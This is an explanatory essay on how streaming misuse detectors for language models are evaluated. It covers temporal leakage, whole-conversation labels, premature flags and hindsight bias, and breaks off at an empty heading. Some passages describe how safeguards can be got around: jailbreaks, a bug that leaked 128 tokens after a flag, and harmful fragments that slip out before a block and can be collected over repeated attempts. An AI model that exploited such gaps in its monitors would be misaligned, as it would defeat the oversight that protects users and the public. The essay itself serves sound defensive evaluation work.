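# Temporal leakage and hindsight in evaluating deployed misuse detectors

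## What does a misuse detector know when it has to decide?

A misuse detector is a classifier or monitor that scores an AI system's prompts, replies or conversations for harmful use. A high score triggers a block, a flag or a human review. Companies that run large language models use these detectors to keep people from getting help with, for example, chemical weapons or computer intrusion.

A deployed misuse detector has to act while the conversation is still going on, but its developers usually measure it afterwards, on finished and labelled records. These records contain things nobody knew at the time, such as how the conversation ended, what a reviewer later concluded, or which attacks became popular the following month. Temporal leakage occurs when some of this later knowledge gets into the detector or its settings, making its measured performance better than its performance in use.

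### Where the detector sits

At the earliest, a detector can check the prompt before the model replies. It can also check the reply while the model is generating it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combined the two, with one classifier checking the input and another checking the output as it streamed.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the reply alongside it, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time. It was designed to catch harmful requests that look innocent in pieces and become recognisable only once the model starts to put the pieces together. Red-teamers, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf, found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older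 pair of classifiers over 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. Two is a small number for estimating a rate, but a lower rate makes sense because the newer classifier had more text to work with.

A detector can also follow the whole conversation so far. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), for example, describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues built at the AI company Reflection AI. This small network of about 350,000 parameters reads the guarded model's internal activations at every token and keeps a running summary of everything earlier. It flags a conversation at the first token whose score exceeds a set limit.

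At each later position, the detector has more information but can prevent less. The last position is review after the fact, when a human or a slower model has the complete record and plenty of time. The reviewer can close an account or supply labels for the next detector, but the reply has already been sent.

Some evaluations avoid leakage from later turns by testing single prompts. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 post from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compared commercial products on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised variants. Time still matters in such tests, because a product's makers may have known a given disguise when they trained it.

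### Thresholds and error rates

A detector produces a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the detector acts. Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. The table below is based on 10,100 conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, here 99%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 1%. Half of the flags are still wrong because the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, is only about 1% in this table. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) uses the same proportions to illustrate the base-rate fallacy, which is interpreting error rates without considering how rare the target is. Real misuse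 may be much rarer. With one harmful conversation for every 10,000 harmless ones, the same detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every 99 harmful conversations it caught.

Another measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on the threshold or the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors. But it is a poor guide to what an operator will experience, because the operator has to run one threshold on one stream of traffic with its own base rate.

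The unit of counting also matters. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe catches 93.1% of harmful chunks, where a chunk is a stretch of conversation covering one request, action or explanation. They set the threshold so that the probe flags at most 5% of harmless validation *traces*, which are whole recorded sessions. Because the recall is per chunk and the false positive limit is per session, the two numbers do not fit into one table like the one above.

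Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow deployment through December 2025, recording its verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries, a figure that includes both hits and false alarms. If misuse is rare, the FPR per query cannot be much above 0.05%, but the figure can't be used to estimate recall, because nobody knows how many harmful queries went unflagged.

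### Three timestamps

To tell whether an evaluation leaks future information, an evaluator needs to know when each item occurred, when the detector had to act on it, and when the operator learned its true label.

Suppose a user sends a message at 14:02 on 3 March, and the detector has to pass or block the reply by 14:03. On 20 March a reviewer confirms that the user wanted working malware. If the operator trains a new version of the detector on 10 March, it can learn from the message but not from the verdict. A version trained on 1 April can learn from both. To measure how well the operator would have done on this conversation, an evaluator has to test a detector that the operator could have had running at 14:03 on 3 March.

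An item's score may depend only on *A(d)*, the information available at its decision time *d*. At any time *t*, *A(t)* consists of every text with event time *e* ≤ *t*, every label with label time *l* ≤ *t*, and every setting that the operator had fixed by *t*. Temporal leakage is any breach of this rule, in building the detector or in running it.

The rule covers the data used to build a detector as well as the detector's inputs. Alfano and colleagues define their probe so that the score at each token depends only on the activations up to and including that token. Researchers call such a detector causal, and its inputs satisfy the rule. But the probe's weights and alert threshold also come from data. A causal detector can still leak if, for example, its developers trained it on attacks that first appeared a month after the conversations in the test.

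An evaluation needs hindsight, because somebody has to establish what really happened and later evidence is often the best available. The decision of 3 March should be judged against the verdict of 20 March, but it is illegitimate for that verdict to reach the detector under test, its training set or its threshold. Alfano and colleagues use hindsight to prepare their data but keep it from the probe. Offline, a language model reads each complete conversation and divides it into chunks, and a judge model then labels each chunk from the conversation up to that point. When the probe scores a token, it has no access to the chunk boundaries or to anything that comes later.

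### Where later information gets in

| Entry point | How the breach happens |
|---|---|
| Labels | The evaluator stamps a verdict that only the last turn justified on every earlier turn, or trains on verdicts that had not yet come back. |
| Inputs | The detector receives the full conversation instead of the prefix (the part that existed at decision time), or a field that somebody filled in later, such as "account banned". |
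| Splits | Random shuffling puts later attacks into the training set and earlier ones into the test set. |
| Thresholds | Developers choose the cut-off after looking at scores on the test data. |
| Replayed traffic | The recording continues past the point where the new detector would have blocked, so its later turns come from a conversation that would not have taken place. |

Researchers have studied the shuffled split most closely in malware detection, where several teams have found evaluations that mix past and present samples. The other entries are less familiar, and an evaluator who splits the data correctly can still make any of those mistakes.

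### How common leakage has been elsewhere

The problem is older than language models. In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman and colleagues (2012) defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". They complained that researchers had left the idea largely unexplored, although practitioners already considered it one of the worst mistakes in data mining.

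Kaufman and colleagues based their argument on individual cases rather than counts. They drew on their own industry projects and on disputes around public contests, including the INFORMS 2010 Data Mining Challenge and the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge. The winners of the social network contest succeeded partly by de-anonymising the data, which they acknowledge in the title of their paper. Kaufman and colleagues proposed a discipline for managing the data, followed by a "learn-predict separation". Their key word was "legitimately". Whether a piece of information leaks depends on what the modeller is trying to predict and when, so it cannot be determined by inspecting the data alone.

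Arvind Narayanan, one of the contest's winners, later helped do the counting. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together had found errors in 294 papers. All 22 reviews found leakage. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan present their count as a lower bound because most reviewers had read only the papers and not the code. However, the count doesn't show how common leakage is, because they looked for reviews that reported problems.

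They sort leakage into eight types, one of which is "temporal leakage". Their definition is narrower than the rule above because it covers only the split between training and test data. It says that when a model predicts the future, no test data should be older than the training data. Their category of illegitimate features also includes timing errors. In their example, a study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient used drugs against high blood pressure. That information would not exist yet for a new patient, and where it does exist, the prediction is trivial. An "account banned" field would create the same problem for a misuse detector.

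Four of the 41 reviews on the running list name temporal leakage. It affected 11 of 58 papers in the software engineering review and 3 of 9 in the IT operations review. The other two, in law and political science, list it with other errors, so their totals don't show how many papers it affected.

Leakage can also change which method appears to perform best. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies of civil war prediction in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The complex models lost that advantage once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

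Their survey covers scientific claims, not products. A common remedy is to try the model on a small scale in production and see what happens, which they judge unsuitable for science. The operator of a misuse detector can do this, and Anthropic's shadow deployment is an example.

Arp and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2022) examined 30 papers from the four leading security venues for ten pitfalls, with two reviewers reading each paper independently. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. "Data snooping", their term for training with data that would not be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73% of the papers. The journal version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), reports that it was fully present in 57%. Thresholds or other parameters depended on the test set in 10%, though papers often described their tuning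 in too little detail for the reviewers to judge.

The 73% covers three faults. Test snooping means using the test set before the final evaluation. Temporal snooping means ignoring the order of events. Arp and colleagues extend it to the reuse of well-known old datasets, since researchers already know what works on them, and many public collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) would count. Selective snooping means cleaning the data with knowledge that an operator would not have. They also warn against dropping items with uncertain labels from a test set. Alfano and colleagues' judge leaves a chunk unlabelled when its lines of reasoning disagree, and their test scores only labelled chunks. The 93.1% therefore excludes the cases that were hard for the judge, which a deployed probe would still have to score.

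In a newer review, *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues checked 72 papers on language models from 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls. The review was written for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers' authors discussed only 15.7% of the instances. Data leakage was present, partly present or likely in 47 papers, about 65%, although a later passage of *Chasing Shadows* gives 57%.

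Of those 47 papers, 27 fall under "likely". That label generally means the test data was public before the model's training cut-off, so the model may have been trained on it. Evertz and colleagues tested how much such overlap could matter by fine-tuning a code model to find software vulnerabilities and adding test items to its training set. Adding 20% of the test data raised the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, by 0.08 to 0.11. The gain grew almost in proportion to the amount added.

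They then looked for actual leakage and found none. They gave seven commercial and open models the first halves of 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on a code change) and 100 functions from a well-known public dataset, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of them. The 65% therefore includes many suspected cases, at least one of which did not hold up. They advise drawing test data from after the model's training cut-off wherever possible. For a misuse detector built on a language model, the evaluator also has to account for that cut-off, which can fall well before anyone began to train the detector itself.

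## What is hidden when a whole conversation gets one label?

Most datasets for misuse detectors attach one label to each finished reply or conversation, and annotators mark the whole text harmful if any part of it is. A deployed detector has only the prefix, the text written so far, so the label applies to a different text from the one the detector classifies.

Suppose a user asks about garden chemicals for six turns and at turn seven gets the model to explain how to make a toxic gas. An annotator who reads the whole conversation will correctly call it harmful, but that label does not show whether a detector should have acted at turn three. If an evaluator uses the label to grade the detector's decision at turn three, information from turn seven leaks into the grade.

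*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Zscaler, labels a whole conversation a jailbreak if any of the model's turns contains harmful content that the user obtained by manipulation. The paper's network compares each turn with all earlier and later ones, so later turns can change how it processes earlier ones. On 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Its F1 score was 0.9394, against 0.8691 for the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7.

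The network received each conversation up to the last user turn, or only the most recent 24 turns if the conversation was longer than that. Hu and colleagues also define an optional streaming version, which would score the conversation after every turn and raise an alert at the first score above the threshold. Their main results all come from completed conversations.

Those results may not carry over to early turns. In one of their attack types, the user starts on a benign topic and moves towards a harmful request over 6 to 34 turns. The network's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each part of its input, differed more between jailbreaks and safe conversations in the later turns. At turn 21, the weight on individual words was about 16 times as high in jailbreaks as in safe conversations. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what a network relies on, but if most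 of the evidence comes late, the 92.1% does not estimate recall at turn five.

### How a premature flag gets credit

A streaming detector produces a score for every token, sentence or turn. To compare these scores with a single label, an evaluator has to reduce them to one number, and the usual choice is the maximum:

*S* = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₜ)

The reply counts as flagged if its maximum score, *S*, exceeds the threshold. *S* does not depend on where in the reply that score occurred, so a flag at any point counts as correct.

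Suppose a ten-sentence reply starts giving harmful instructions at sentence eight. One detector peaks at 0.9 on sentence eight. Another peaks at 0.9 on sentence one, a polite greeting, because the user's question mentioned a weapon. Both get *S* = 0.9 and count as correct. The second detector would have prevented the harm, but nothing in the text up to that point distinguished this reply from a refusal that opened with the same greeting.

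Measures of detection speed can have the same gap. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks a reply after each completed sentence. The paper reports Detection@K, the share of harmful replies flagged within the first K sentences, wherever the harm begins. A detector that flagged the first sentence of every reply would score 100% at K = 1. The paper's second measure, the share of harmless replies flagged at any point, would expose such a detector. But that measure leaves out premature flags on replies that later turn harmful, and Detection@K counts those flags as successes.

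Their results also show that a detector trained on complete text can perform badly on prefixes. On StreamSafe, the benchmark they built, the open moderation model WildGuard-7B reached an F1 of 95.4% on finished replies. When they ran it on successively longer prefixes of each reply, it flagged 45.15% of the harmless replies at least once. Someone who had only the F1 score could deploy the detector without knowing that it would interrupt so many harmless replies. StreamSafe may be unusually hard because it includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. On their four other benchmarks, WildGuard flagged between 5.71% and 26.04% of harmless replies at least once.

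### Small error rates add up

Repeated checks can turn a small error rate into a large one. If a detector wrongly flags a harmless turn with probability *p*, and the turns are independent, the probability of at least one false flag in *n* turns is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 50, this comes to about 4.9%. Among 10,000 harmless conversations of 50 turns each, about 490 would get at least one false flag. To keep the rate per conversation at 0.1%, an operator would need a rate per turn of about 0.002%.

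Real turns are not independent, because a conversation about pharmacology can set off the same detector repeatedly. If all the false flags fell in conversations that the detector flagged at every turn, the rate per conversation would be 0.1%. If no conversation had more than one false flag, the rate would be 5%. Assuming independence gives 4.9%, which is close to that upper limit and therefore a cautious figure for planning.

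The same arithmetic helps explain WildGuard's result. The average reply in Yu and colleagues' latency test had 16 short chunks. With 16 independent checks, a false positive rate of about 3.7% per check would flag 45% of harmless replies. Hu and colleagues' 2.8% false positive rate comes from a single check per conversation. Their test conversations average 9.3 turns, about five of them from the user. Five independent checks at that rate, one per user turn, would flag about 13% of harmless conversations.

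Some detectors wait for more evidence before they act. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a streaming detector that flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that lets the operator choose how many harmful tokens must accumulate before generation stops. If errors on successive tokens were independent, requiring two in a row would cut the error rate from 0.1% to 0.0001%. Neighbouring tokens share almost all their context, so the real gain is probably much smaller, and an evaluator has to measure it on whole conversations. Hospitals face the same problem with alarms that rescore a patient throughout a stay.

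### A thousand identical openings

Suppose that 1,000 conversations open with the same words and that 20 of them later turn harmful. At the end of the shared opening, a detector has the same input for every conversation, so it must give them all the same score. It can flag all of them, stopping 20 harmful conversations and 980 harmless ones, or it can flag none. Its AUC at this point is exactly 0.5, however good the detector is.

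If an evaluator applies each conversation's final label to its opening, a detector that flags no openings gets 20 misses. It could have avoided them only by raising 980 false alarms.

A detector can also score well on copied labels by guessing. In real datasets the openings are rarely identical, and harmful and harmless conversations often come from different sources. Hu and colleagues, for example, took most of their harmless conversations from public collections of ordinary chats, while their jailbreaks came from red-teaming datasets and synthetic generation. Conversations from such different sources may differ in length, punctuation or style. A detector that learns these differences can separate the 20 from the 980 in a test, but it will fail in use, where both kinds of conversation come from the same stream of users. Hu and colleagues try to counter this by adding harmless conversations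 built to resemble attacks.

A detector can fairly be judged on a prefix against either of two targets. One is present harm, meaning whether anything harmful has appeared yet. Nothing harmful appears in the shared opening, so the detector is correct not to flag it in any of the 1,000 cases. The other is the probability of later harm, which is 2% in every case, so a detector that outputs 2% is right about all of them, including the 20 that later turn harmful. An evaluator can check such forecasts by collecting many prefixes with scores near 2% and counting how many turned harmful. This is a legitimate use of hindsight because the endings test the forecasts as a group, and no single ending counts as an error.

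An operator can act on such a forecast, but flagging conversations at 2% makes sense only if stopping one harmful conversation justifies interrupting 49 harmless ones. Often the operator can wait another turn and learn more.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a detector on the second target. For a prompt *x* and the first *t* tokens of a reply, they define the value of the prefix as

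*V*(*x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ) = E[*O*(*x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ + continuation)]

Here *O* is a safety judge's score between 0 and 1 for the completed reply, and E is the average over plausible continuations. In their example, a reply begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector of present harm may pass it because it contains no instructions yet, but its value is high because most continuations would be harmful. They reject copied labels because these would mark a word like "The" as unsafe whenever it opened an unsafe reply.

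To estimate the value, they have four language models write four continuations each and average the judge's 16 scores. A copied final label estimates the same value from a single continuation, the one that occurred. Each label is 0 or 1, but over all 1,000 openings the labels would average to the correct 2%. In practice, most openings appear only once in a dataset, so this averaging isn't possible.

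Balancing a dataset also distorts the risk a detector learns. If a developer keeps all 20 harmful conversations and only 20 of the 980 harmless ones, the shared opening leads to harm in half the sample. A detector trained on it will learn a risk of 50% instead of 2%. Hu and colleagues' training set is 49% jailbreaks, so it can help a detector learn what attacks look like but can't be used to estimate how often an opening leads to one.

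One weakness of forecasts is that the probability depends on which model writes the continuation. Kavumba and colleagues used models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model that refuses more often than these would make the same prefix less dangerous, so a detector trained on their estimates would overstate the risk for that model.

### A benchmark with harmless openings

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Sing Team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a detector and a benchmark for testing it on prefixes. SingProbe is a small network that reads a language model's internal activations while the model writes. At every token, it scores the user's intent, the safety of the reply and the risk of hallucination. The team adapted it to 29 open models.

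SingStreamBench was built because existing safety tests gave each reply one label and contained few replies with a long harmless opening. Most of the harmful replies in those tests became harmful almost immediately. A detector could therefore do well by reacting to a harmful question, without showing that it could avoid flagging a reply until harm appeared.

SingStreamBench has six tiers:

| Tier | Question | Reply | Purpose |
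|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Measure ordinary performance |
| 1 | Harmful | Safe refusal | Find detectors that react to the question alone |
| 2 | Original | Harmless opening, harmless continuation | Find detectors that react to the opening |
| 3 | Original | Background or disclaimer, then harmful content | See whether a harmless opening delays detection |
| 4 | Background text, then the original question | Original harmful reply | See whether a complicated question confuses the detector |
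| 5 | One harmful question among harmless ones | Harmless material, then harmful content | Combine both difficulties |

Tiers 1 and 2 in the table contain only harmless replies, so any flag there is a false alarm. Tier 2 closely resembles the example of the thousand openings, because its conversations begin with harmless openings of the kind that precede harm and then continue safely.

The Sing Team started with question-and-reply pairs from existing datasets and kept only those whose labels three judge models all confirmed. The same models wrote the added material. One of them, Kimi-K2.6, then labelled each reply by judging the first sentence, then the first two together, and so on, stopping as soon as it judged the text so far harmful. Judging sentences together matters because a sentence such as "heat it to this temperature" may be harmful only when read after the sentences before it.

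The full benchmark has 2,428 samples, and a core set of 210 has also passed manual verification. The unanimity rule makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the ambiguous cases, a practice Arp and colleagues call selective snooping.

The labels also contain a little hindsight. When the judge finds a prefix harmful, the team dates the harm from the start of the newest sentence, even though the judge has read the whole sentence and the first few words may be neutral. Kavumba and colleagues noticed the same problem in another dataset and chose the end of the sentence as their reference point.

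The Sing Team compared detectors in two ways. Response-level AUC compares the maximum score in each reply with the reply's single label. Token-level AUC compares each token's score with that token's label, so high scores during a harmless opening count against the detector. The table below shows some of their results, and its first two columns are averages over SingStreamBench, its full version and FineHarm, a dataset by Li and colleagues.

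| Detector | Response-level AUC | Token-level AUC | Token-level AUC, 210 verified samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 0.9912 | 0.9193 | 0.9090 |
| SingProbe | 0.9887 | 0.9481 | 0.9599 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ method | 0.9875 | 0.9478 | 0.9533 |
| Equal weight on every token | 0.9739 | 0.9228 | 0.9175 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, strict | 0.9640 | 0.8988 | 0.8896 |

Of the four probes (the first four rows), Kelp, a method from Alibaba, has the highest response-level AUC but the lowest token-level AUC. A developer choosing between these probes by response-level AUC would pick the one that is worst at locating the harm.

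This reversal is weaker at the response level, where Kelp leads SingProbe by only 0.0025, which could easily be noise. Kelp trails by 0.029 at the token level and by 0.051 on the verified samples. On FineHarm the token-level gap is only 0.004, so the reversal comes almost entirely from SingStreamBench, which supplies two of the three test sets in the average.

The Sing Team also built the benchmark, the winning probe and its own versions of the rival probes. It trained all four probes on the same data and the same base model, so this is a fair comparison of the training methods as the team implemented them, but it does not measure Kelp or Constitutional Classifiers++ as their own developers run them. SingProbe's lead of 0.0003 over the Constitutional Classifiers++ method is negligible, and that method was ahead on the full version of SingStreamBench.

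The row for equal weights shows how much copied labels hurt training. All four probes learned from whole-reply labels. The equal-weight probe applies the final label equally to every token, including the harmless ones at the start. SingProbe gives more weight to tokens that already have high scores, so the harmless opening of a harmful reply has little influence on training, and the worst false alarms in a harmless reply get the most correction. This weighting starts weak and grows as the scores spread apart, which keeps early noise from dominating. On the verified samples, it raised token-level AUC from 0.9175 to 0.9599 without any new labels.

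Token-level AUC is appropriate only if present harm is the right target. In a separate experiment, the Sing Team tested whether SingProbe's scores on harmless openings predicted later harm. They took 500 openings annotated as safe, recorded the score at the end of each, and had the model Ling-3.0-flash continue each one eight times. A separate judge model rated the continuations. About 2% were unsafe in the group of openings with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest.

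Every high score in that top group would count as a false alarm if the evaluation tests for present harm, but many would count as useful warnings if it tests forecasts, even though more than half of the continuations stayed safe. A published result therefore needs to state which of the two it measures.

The experiment also provides a real case like the example of the thousand openings. Of its 500 openings, 350 came from conversations labelled unsafe, so copying those labels to the openings would have marked 70% of them harmful. When Ling-3.0-flash continued the openings, only 12% of the continuations were unsafe. Part of this gap is probably due to the change of model, since the original replies came from older datasets and Ling-3.0-flash may produce unsafe replies less often than the models that wrote them. Whatever the cause, the conversation labels were a poor guide to how risky these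 openings were with Ling-3.0-flash.

### How developers label prefixes

The Qwen Team look for the point where a harmful reply becomes harmful by having several language models continue the text from each token. If at least 85% of the completed replies are unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate for that point. The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations in pilot experiments.

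Relying on continuations alone can place the onset too early, because some models readily produce harmful text from an innocent beginning. The team therefore also have a judge model assess each candidate prefix, based only on the text so far. The onset is the first token that passes both tests, and every later token gets the reply's original label. In the example of the thousand openings, only 2% of continuations would be harmful, so this method would correctly leave the opening unmarked.

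To test the resulting detector, the team asked people to find the earliest unsafe or controversial sentence in each reply. The detector's first flag fell inside the chosen sentence in nearly 86% of the 813 replies that remained after cases of annotator disagreement were removed. A harder set of 569 samples also included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly. The detector found the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of these samples.

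Qwen3Guard's 86.0% is less impressive than it looks. Kavumba and colleagues found that the annotated sentence came first in 91% of the same 813 replies, so a detector that flagged the first token of every reply would have an exact hit rate of about 91%. All 813 replies are unsafe, so false alarms on harmless replies don't affect the hit rate. It needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate on harmless replies, and the test set needs more replies that start harmlessly.

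Li and colleagues used a less laborious method to label FineHarm, which contains about 29,000 prompts and replies. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or benign. Software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and left the function words unmarked. Li and colleagues chose this rule after two others gave worse results, including one that had a strong language model pick out the harmful words.

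The rule labels individual words, but those labels do not show when harm becomes recognisable. In a sentence about poisoning someone's tea, it would mark "tea" as harmful. The Sing Team inspected the labels by hand and found substantial noise. They also object to labelling single words at all, because harm often depends on how words are combined.

Li and colleagues found harmful words spread roughly evenly through the replies, and concluded that a detector could hardly exploit their position. This is consistent with the Sing Team's complaint that harm usually begins near the start. One would expect an even spread if most replies are harmful from the beginning, because if harm began at many different points and then continued, harmful words would become more common towards the end. FineHarm can therefore lack the harmless openings that a streaming test needs, even though its harmful words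 are evenly spread.

Li and colleagues also use the reply's ending during training. A second scoring unit classifies the complete reply from its last token, and the detector is penalised if this unit classifies the reply as "harmful" but no individual token has a high score. They remove the unit before deployment, so the deployed detector runs on the prefix alone.

In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the real endings of replies to train a detector to predict what comes next. They cut replies at random points and had GPT-4o write, from each prefix, a summary of the probable continuation and a safety assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the predicted continuation with the real one. Wang and colleagues then discarded examples in which the two differed too much or the assessment contradicted the true label.

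In use, FreoStream can't see the rest of the text, so when its basic detector flags a token, a second component predicts the rest from the prefix. The system blocks only if both components classify the text as unsafe. This helps with phrases like "how to overdose", which may be part of advice on prevention. With GPT-4o as the protected model, adding the prediction step reduced the share of sensitive but harmless cases wrongly blocked from 28.71% to 7.20%. The share of successful attacks rose slightly, from 12.03% to 12.51%.

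The filter may still distort what the system learns about risk. GPT-4o would presumably predict a harmless continuation for each of the thousand identical openings. The filter would keep the 980 cases in which that prediction was right and discard the 20 in which it was wrong. In the resulting training data, the opening would never lead to harm.

All these methods use later text to prepare training data. The rule on available information allows this as long as the conversations ended before training began. The table shows what the rule allows in training and in a test.

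| Use of later text | In training | In a test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding where harm began | Legitimate | Legitimate for scoring, if the detector never receives the later text |
| Estimating risk from continuations | Legitimate | Legitimate for checking forecasts |
| Copying the final label to every prefix | Allowed, but noisy | Illegitimate as a verdict on present harm |
| Discarding cases with surprising endings | Allowed, but it distorts the learned risk | Illegitimate, because it removes the hard cases |
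| Giving the detector the ending or a summary of it | Allowed for a part that the developer removes before use | Illegitimate |

### Annotators who know the ending

People who know how something ended find it hard to judge how it looked beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a short account of a little-known event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some first learned which outcome had supposedly occurred. Participants who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, compared with about 57% among those told that the British had won.

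Fischhoff then asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still too high. Telling people to ignore the ending is therefore a weak safeguard.

The effect also occurs among professionals reviewing their own field. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points.

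An annotator deciding whether a detector should have acted at turn three is in a similar position to these reviewers. After reading the toxic gas instructions at turn seven, the annotator may find the earlier questions about garden chemicals sinister. This bias would make the misuse appear to start earlier than it did, and a detector that flagged too early would look better than it should. Neither study used chat transcripts, so an evaluator can't use them to estimate the size of this effect in misuse labels.

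Annotators can avoid hindsight by reading the conversation one turn or sentence at a time and recording each judgement before seeing more, since they cannot forget an ending once they have read it. Kimi-K2.6 labelled SingStreamBench in this way, and the Qwen Team's judge model also received only the prefix. The team's human annotators instead chose the earliest unsafe sentence from a segmented reply, which would normally let them read the rest. Hindsight could explain some of the 91% of onsets labelled in the first sentence. A second group of annotators working from prefixes could test this.

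An annotator who sees only the start of a conversation may label "how to overdose" harmful, a mistake they would correct after reading the advice on prevention that follows. Evaluators can keep both the full-text and prefix-only judgements, using the first to establish what happened and the second to decide what a detector could reasonably have inferred from the text available at that point.

### When one label is enough

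Developers can reply that whole-conversation labels are cheap and plentiful, and that operators do much of their work after the conversation ends. The labels suit that work, because a reviewer deciding whether to close an account has the complete record, and a detector that helps the reviewer should have it too. Hu and colleagues' test is a reasonable evaluation of such a detector.

Whole-reply labels take little work to produce, and they also work for training. SingProbe learned to locate harm from them by changing the weight on each token. Adding prefix labels may still help. Yu and colleagues found that it raised the share of harmful replies caught within two sentences from 66.92% to 89.75% on StreamSafe. However, this metric, Detection@K, counts premature flags as successes, and their comparison does not include false positive rates, so some of the gain could come from flagging more often.

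The case for prefix labels is strongest in testing, because evaluators need far fewer of them than developers need for training. For a detection rate near 90%, a random sample of 210 harmful conversations gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, and a sample of 813 gives about two.

Harmless conversations rarely need a separate label for each prefix. If the whole text contains nothing harmful, neither does any prefix, although some openings look dangerous until later text explains them. One quick label therefore covers every decision in the conversation, and an evaluator can use thousands of such conversations to measure false alarms. Only harmful conversations, a small minority of real traffic, require the slow work of finding the onset of harm.

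## Did the alarm come before the harm?

If a detector flags 90 of 100 harmful conversations by the time they end, but 30 of those flags come only after the user has received the harmful reply, its recall is 90% and its recall in time, which counts only flags that precede the harm, is 60%.

An evaluator who has one label and one verdict per finished conversation can calculate only the 90%. That figure is enough for review after the fact, but an operator who wants to block harmful replies will get the 60%.

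To calculate recall in time, an evaluator needs to know where the onset and the first flag occurred, and what the user had seen when the flag came. A detector that reads the user's message before the model answers can block a harmful reply in the same turn. If the detector reads the reply after the user does, a flag at that turn is too late. Some systems hold back each reply until the detector has checked it, so a flag at that turn is in time, but every user has to wait.

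### What the user sees before a block

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built an output classifier that scores a reply at every token and stops the stream when the score crosses a threshold. They trained it to predict from each prefix whether the complete reply would be harmful. But their main automated tests used complete replies, so a classifier whose score crossed the threshold only at the last token would have passed.

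In an appendix, they checked whether harmful text would have reached the user before the block. On 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, the whole system blocked 96.70%. Where the output classifier rather than the input classifier had made the block, they cut the output at the first token to cross the threshold, leaving what a user would have seen. A language model then compared each cut output with the answer of a model trained to help with anything. It rated 117 of the cut outputs harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

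This is good evidence that late blocks were rare for the system as a whole. Adding the 330 outputs that the system never blocked gives at most 447 failures, or about 4.5%.

The figure of 117 late blocks in 10,000 attempts is weaker evidence about the output classifier. The 10,000 include attempts that the input classifier stopped before there was a reply to cut, and the appendix doesn't report how many. If the output classifier alone had stopped 2,000 attempts, the 117 late blocks would be 5.9% of its blocks. If it had stopped 500, they would be 23%.

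The judge also compared each fragment with a full answer, so it could rate a fragment as harmless even if it contained one useful step. An attacker who tried repeatedly might collect several such fragments.

This test, like Yu and colleagues' Detection@K, does not penalise premature blocks, so the 1.17% should be reported with a false-alarm rate. Sharma and colleagues report that the classifiers raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to rule out indiscriminate early blocking.

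The test assumes that the stream stops as soon as the score crosses the threshold. That assumption had already failed in an earlier prototype, where an implementation error let red-teamers receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag. One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on nearly every question in a domain, until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this error. An evaluator should cut the reply where the deployed system stops, which may be after the flag.

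### Four measures of timing

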